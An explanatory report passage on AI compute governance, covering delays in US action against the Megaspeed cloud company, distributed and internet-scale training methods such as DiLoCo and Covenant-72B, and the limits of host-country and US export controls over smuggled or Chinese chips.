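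The companies acted within weeks of being alerted to the customer, while the government took years, though not all of that time went into detection. *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 2026. It also reports that Washington held off listing DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, and that Senator Pete Ricketts wants to know why the Megaspeed decision took so long. The government could probably have listed Megaspeed in 2025 if it had treated the matter as more urgent.

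These cases can't show how long detection usually takes, because nobody knows how many customers remain undetected. Journalists also prompted the Microsoft cut-off, after Microsoft's own monitoring had apparently missed the problem. The listing stops Megaspeed from buying more American chips, since BIS will presume that it should deny a licence, but it doesn't switch off the servers Megaspeed already has.

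An investigation that takes two years is too slow to stop a training run, but it can still prevent the next one if the customer needs new chips. Checks before delivery work better, and the November rule requires them. Tencent never trained anything on the chips that Oracle reportedly withdrew.

### Training across distant sites

Host countries can stop a large training run fairly easily because it normally takes place at one site. Each group of chips trains on different data, and all the groups combine their updates to the model after every step, which requires an extremely fast network. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

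Newer methods need much less communication. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before it exchanges updates with the others. This reduces data traffic by a factor of up to 500, with a small loss of quality that grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six.

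*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model produced by what its developers say is the largest training run of this kind over the public internet. Anyone with at least eight B200s could join or leave at any time. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. The table compares the model with two earlier internet runs and with Llama 2, which Meta trained in the usual way in 2023. The compute figures are estimates based on six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

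| Model | Parameters | Training data | Compute | Time on 757 H100s | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (internet) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 2 days | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience (internet) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 11 days | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (internet) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 18 days | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 (data centre) | 70 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 32 days | 65.6% |

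Covenant-72B roughly matches a data-centre model from three years earlier, and better training data may explain part of its score. A company could do the same amount of computation in less than three weeks on 757 rented H100s. So for now, a company that can rent up to the US threshold gains very little from training over the internet.

That could change, because these runs are growing fast. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest had used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models, but their scale was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the leading models. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect this to happen in the 2020s, because volunteers and small companies will struggle to assemble enough chips, but it thinks they could train something like GPT-4. At its peak speed, Folding@home, a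 volunteer project that simulates proteins, would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

A network of volunteers would also be hard to shut down. *Agora* (2026) describes a public run in which each participant holds only part of the model. No host or provider could stop such a run alone, but a single participant could not keep a full copy of the model.

Large companies that link their own data centres matter more at present. Kryś and colleagues report that developers trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several sites, at distances they haven't published. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that lets a run continue when a site drops out. A central program combines updates from whichever sites are available, and the missing site catches up when it returns. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips that each failed about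 once a year, the chips did useful work 40% of the time when they formed a single group and 80% when they formed eight separate groups. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way across four American regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, matched the quality of training in one data centre.

Spreading GPUs across countries does weaken the control of a host country that acts alone. If the Brazilian company spread its 4,000 GPUs evenly over eight countries, Malaysia could remove only an eighth of them, and the run would continue. But the GPUs would do the work of about 2,700 in one place, a loss of about a third, and the company would be exposed to eight governments, eight power grids and possibly several providers.

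Distance protects the company much less from its provider, the provider's home state or the United States. If the French provider ran all eight sites, it could suspend all of them as quickly as one. The chips would still be American, and the November rule counts linked data centres together. It isn't clear whether two unrelated providers' sites count as linked if one restricted customer splits a job between them. Each provider would see a modest customer, and encryption would hide the job's purpose, so the providers would have to compare records to notice the split.

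*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that within a decade, governments could lose the ability to physically detect leading training runs if distributed training keeps scaling. That seems plausible for runs the size of GPT-4's. The largest runs will probably stay visible for longer, because they need a lot of power at each site even when split among many. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, or more than 800 megawatts per site, and expects developers to build bigger single sites first. Kryś and colleagues also think that export controls will remain relevant, because developers will still need as many chips even if the new methods let them put those chips in different places.

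### Hosts that refuse, and chips outside American control

Most of these restrictions need some help from the host country. A government that objects to American policy can refuse inspections, keep its company registers closed, and forbid operators from giving customers' names to foreigners.

US threats of import restrictions and blacklisting have little effect on a country the US has already sanctioned heavily. Such a country can't legally buy the best American chips, but it can keep using any it already has. China is the largest case. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled there by the end of 2025 is about 870 times what the threshold allows at one site. No provider or government outside China can switch those chips off.

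Chips from Chinese designers are also largely beyond the reach of US restrictions. A Malaysian bank with business in New York would probably heed BIS's warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, but a company that works only in China has little reason to. If Huawei could supply large data centres abroad, a host country could offer compute that doesn't depend on American chips. The shortage of Chinese chips makes that unlikely in the next two years, but in the 2030s such compute may be the most important limit on what Washington can do.

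Until then, users beyond the US government's reach pay more for their compute. At October 2026 prices, a company buying Nvidia B300s inside China paid about five times as much per chip as one buying them abroad. An army that needs 64 chips can easily afford that, but for a company that needs 100,000, the price may determine whether the project goes ahead.
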